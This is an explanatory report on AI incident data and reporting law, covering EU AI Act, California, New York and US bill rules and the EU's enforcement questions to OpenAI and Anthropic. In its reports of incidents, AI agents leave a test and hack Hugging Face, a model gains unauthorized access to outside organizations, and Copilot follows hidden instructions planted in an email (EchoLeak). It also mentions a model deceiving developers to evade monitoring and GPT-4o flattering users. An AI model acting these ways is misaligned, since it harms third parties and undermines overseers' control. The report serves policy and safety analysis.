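Epoch's data is clearly relevant to arguments about where to set compute thresholds. The claim that it helped lawmakers choose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ is much stronger. This example belongs in the first grade unless a drafting document or legislator's statement relied on Epoch's estimates, which would put it in the second.

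### When a count of reports becomes a claim about harm

The OECD's post about its monitor shows that *reports* of AI incidents were increasing rapidly, but its opening heading is "AI incidents are increasing rapidly worldwide". The post also shows that recorded incidents involving generative AI had grown quickly since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Use of generative AI and press interest in it both soared after that, so the count could have risen even if each use had become safer.

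The post acknowledges that incidents in the media are "only the tip of the iceberg". Readers can infer from this that many incidents are missing, but not whether the true number is rising. A more accurate heading would have been "News reports of AI incidents are increasing rapidly".

This is a mild case, since anyone who read past the heading would have seen the word "reports". It still matters because the OECD presented the monitor as a source of evidence for policy, and a busy official may remember only the heading.

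### What practitioners want from incident data

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, 31 by video and 11 in writing. They also surveyed 44 people, including 29 of those they had consulted. Forty of the 44 said that better ways to estimate how different types of incident are changing over time were "needed" or "greatly needed".

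People wanted these trends for different reasons:

- **Financial companies** wanted evidence to justify security reviews and spending on AI governance, and thought it could help insurers set terms. Some compliance teams were relying on news links that colleagues passed around.
- **Civil society groups** wanted to show that a harm was growing, which would make their case more persuasive to the few people able to reduce it. One interviewee, an EU policy adviser, thought that a central record of changing risks could support updates to the code of practice under the AI Act.
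- **Government staff** said that even a minimum figure for how often something happens would help with risk assessments.
- **Researchers** were the most willing to apply the method themselves, and one thought that lawyers might cite the results in court filings.

People who test models before release had no use for incident trends. They said their priorities depend on what new models can do and when companies plan to launch them. A capability tracker is likely to be more useful to them than a list of past failures.

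The enthusiasm is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers were asking about their own project and most respondents had already discussed it with them. For example, 35 people said they would have time to apply the method, but each question takes one to two hours to answer, and saying yes in a survey didn't commit them to doing it.

Mengesha and colleagues also write that survey respondents found it especially hard to know which risks were increasing, but in the published table, 23 of the 44 respondents rated this as easy or very easy and only 13 as hard or very hard. The scale's labels may be reversed, or the task may have been hard only compared with others in the survey.

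The demand for a ready-made source is more convincing, because such a source would take little effort to use. Of the 44 respondents, 42 said they would consult published results if they could trust them. That trust would require clear rules for what counts, a method others can repeat, consistency over time, and openness about biases and missing data. Beyond the project's own aims, the most common request was for more incident data and better ways to filter it.

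## Could reporting required by law replace community-run trackers?

Companies hold much of the evidence that practitioners want, and some laws now require them to give part of it to the authorities. These laws can't yet replace community-run trackers, because they cover few events and the public doesn't see most of the reports. The closest to an exception is driverless cars in the United States, where crash reports are mandatory and public.

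### The rules in December 2026

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Can the public see each report? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | No | In practice, not yet |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No | Yes |
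| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No, only anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | As in California | 72 hours | No | From January 2027 |
| US bill H.R. 9333 | Nobody has to | AI "flaws" | None | Undecided | No |

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's definition of an incident but is stricter. It excludes near misses and covers only cases where an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

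California's SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, it recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
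- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior

Only the last can apply before anyone gets hurt. New York adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its law had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Three of California's four categories apply only to frontier models, meaning those above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold. On a literal reading of the law, one of those models could escape Anthropic's control and injure somebody without the incident falling into any of the three categories.

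Article 73 has a different gap, as it appears to have no systems to cover until December 2027. Its official start date was 2 August 2026, but amendments in July postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those rules will apply from December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring or policing, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons also lists incident reporting among the delayed duties.

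The administrative preparations are also unfinished. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had not published a final version by summer 2026. Only a few countries had told the Commission whom to contact about the Act.

Article 73 won't produce a complete list of serious AI incidents, even once it takes effect. For medical devices and some other products that already have their own reporting rules, it requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI medical device killed a patient, the report would go through the older system for devices.

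The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as scheduled, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), H.R. 9333, would not make reporting mandatory. Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the bill on 18 June, and it went to the House science committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January. A revised text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) build a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. For incidents, NIST would only bring experts together to consider whether voluntary tracking is worthwhile.

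A stricter proposal, U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), followed a week later. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) probably describes the same bill, which would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities.

### Three incidents under these rules

Community databases accept a much wider range of events. The table below takes three incidents from earlier sections and assumes that each happened where the laws apply:

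| Incident | EU high-risk rules, once they apply | EU rules for general-purpose models | California and New York | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping software gets past a financial identity check | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Police arrest a man after software mistranslates his post | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents leave a test and hack Hugging Face | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |

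The AI Act's reporting rules probably don't cover the deepfake fraud, because ordinary face-swapping software is unlikely to count as high-risk and usually doesn't run on one of the largest general-purpose models. The financial company probably knows most about the fraud, but the Act places the reporting duty on the software's provider, who may never hear of it. Bans don't fill this kind of gap either. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited apps that make fake nude images of people without their consent, but the ban doesn't require anyone to report each case.

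In Incident 72, a mistranslated "good morning" post led to a wrongful arrest. A general translation tool probably isn't high-risk under the Act, since nobody built it for policing. The Act does list remote biometric identification as high-risk, so if a false facial recognition match led to an arrest that breached someone's fundamental rights, the provider would have to report it within 15 days.

But that duty won't start until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A false match by an older police system in 2028 might therefore appear only in a community database.

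OpenAI must report serious incidents under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face by agents that left their test did serious harm to property, since a break-in can expose data without damaging anything.

The attack, one of the most widely reported AI incidents of 2026, may have created no duty to report in California. It could count only under the deception category, because nobody died or was injured. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception might not apply, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test. But the state would still have to establish that the agents deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

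### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The attack on Hugging Face has also become a test of the EU's rules. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The Anthropic case concerns a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

The AI Office had first looked at documents that both companies disclosed voluntarily, and judged them insufficient. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the incidents had affected organizations in the EU, according to 界面's *欧盟拟就AI智能体逃逸事件正式调查Anthropic和OpenAI* (2026). A company can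 ignore the same questions from an editor at a community database without risking a fine.

Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

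Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these events. The Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses purely for scientific research, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That exemption is hard to apply to a model that a company intends to sell.

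A separate exemption for testing before a model reaches the market would help the companies more if the models were unreleased at the time. But it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test in which an agent breaks into another organization's computers arguably counts as that.

If the companies win this argument, the EU's reporting duty would miss many of the incidents from which outsiders learn most about new models, because developers test their strongest models before release. Even if the Commission wins, the result may clarify little about incident reporting, because the Commission's questions are mostly about how the companies controlled their models. It could fine them for weak security even if they reported everything on time.

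### What investigators need

Legal powers matter most when they produce evidence that a journalist can't get. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request or a malicious web page. The third group, "cognitive errors", covers failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

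To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs three kinds of evidence:

- **Activity logs:** the user's request, everything the agent read, its written reasoning, and each action it took, with times
- **System records:** the exact version of the model and its surrounding software, recent changes to both, and enough access to rerun the event
- **Tool records:** which tools the agent could use, how it got permission, what each tool returned, and any errors

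EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw listed in the Agent Incident Registry, shows what public notices can leave out. The notices describe the malicious email but not why the attack worked. Copilot may have misclassified the email's hidden instructions as a genuine request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better labeling of outside text might fix the first problem but not the second. Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders also can't judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate without the logs.

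Logs don't always show why an incident happened. An agent's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, even OpenAI could only say that several changes "may have played a part".

Logs may also be deleted before anyone knows to look for them. In 2025, Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. It had agreements with some business customers to store nothing by default. News of OpenAI's agents on a United Nations website took about three months to reach the press, and a 30-day rule would have erased ordinary logs long before then. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer for risky uses, such as agents that can spend money, even when nobody has reported an incident. But longer storage also exposes more private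 conversations to theft or misuse.

The July amendments give the AI Office powers that suit this work and that no community tracker has. For the AI systems it supervises directly, it can order a company to preserve data, explain its system and give investigators access to it, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Its officials can also enter offices, copy records and question staff.

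### McGregor's case for starting with security

In June 2026, McGregor attributed companies' reluctance to record harm to the law of damages. A victim usually has to prove harm to win a case, and a company's own honest account could provide the evidence.

The legal risk to companies has grown. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Character.AI had settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faced a growing number of product liability claims.

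Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which describe problems without calling them harm. McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, so that the people who can fix the product learn from the incidents without adding to the company's liability.

McGregor advises governments to collect reports of AI *security* incidents first and add other harms later. Officials have decades of practice with software vulnerabilities, whereas data on harmful products is contentious. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for the authority to publish such data, and opponents still contest that authority.

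H.R. 9333 largely follows this plan. It defines a flaw as a condition that lets an AI system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. A company could therefore report a flaw without admitting that it had hurt anyone. In *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Rep. Deborah Ross' office, the sponsors compare the program to the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public list of software weaknesses.

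This approach is realistic, but progress has been slow. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub two years before Ross's bill. If Congress passed H.R. 9333 now, NIST would have three years to report on how it was working.

### The case for counting harm from the start

A security database would suit EchoLeak and the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably leave out the arrest of a man over a mistranslation, and many of the incidents involving children, because they didn't involve a security breach.

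Some researchers want the law to require reports of every incident and near miss. The main argument, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, is that harms that look trivial individually can add up to something severe. For example, one rejected loan application is hardly a serious incident, but 10,000 rejections based on applicants' postcodes might be. An authority that receives reports of only the worst incidents may never see such a pattern.

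Critics worry that officials who have to read every report by hand could miss the important ones among many minor ones. The Commission's draft form partly addresses this by limiting the first report to a few details, such as what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaving firm conclusions to a later report. But the form covers only harm to users, so it would leave out a man wrongly arrested because of police software. The OECD's reporting framework covers other groups too.

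McGregor and Kathrin Grosse have argued that the security and safety communities need different methods, and that forcing one community's rules on the other slows both down. If so, a system designed around software flaws may be hard to extend to incidents involving arrests or suicides, which is a reason to doubt that security reporting should come first. Starting with security is still better than no reporting at all, but a government with enough political support for broader reporting has little reason to wait.

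### Confidential reporting

Practices from aviation could also reduce companies' fear of lawsuits. McGregor credits aviation's safety record to a "blameless" culture, in which people report failures because they expect the system to prevent a repeat rather than punish them. US law also bars the use of the national accident investigator's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

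A similar rule for AI could make companies more candid, and confidentiality would protect the private conversations in their logs. But outsiders couldn't check the investigators' work or see which companies keep having the same problem. California's yearly summaries will have this weakness because they leave out names.

A government could reduce that drawback by keeping the logs confidential but publishing a short factual record of each incident, with the date, the system and the harm. Community trackers could then add these records to those they build from news reports. Companies would object to being named, and some might therefore report less, which is a strong reason to make the reports compulsory.

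Reports from companies would still miss harm that the companies haven't noticed. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. Those incidents were visible as faults in a service, but discrimination or bad advice may trigger no alarm, so the company may hear of it only when the person affected complains, sues or talks to a journalist.
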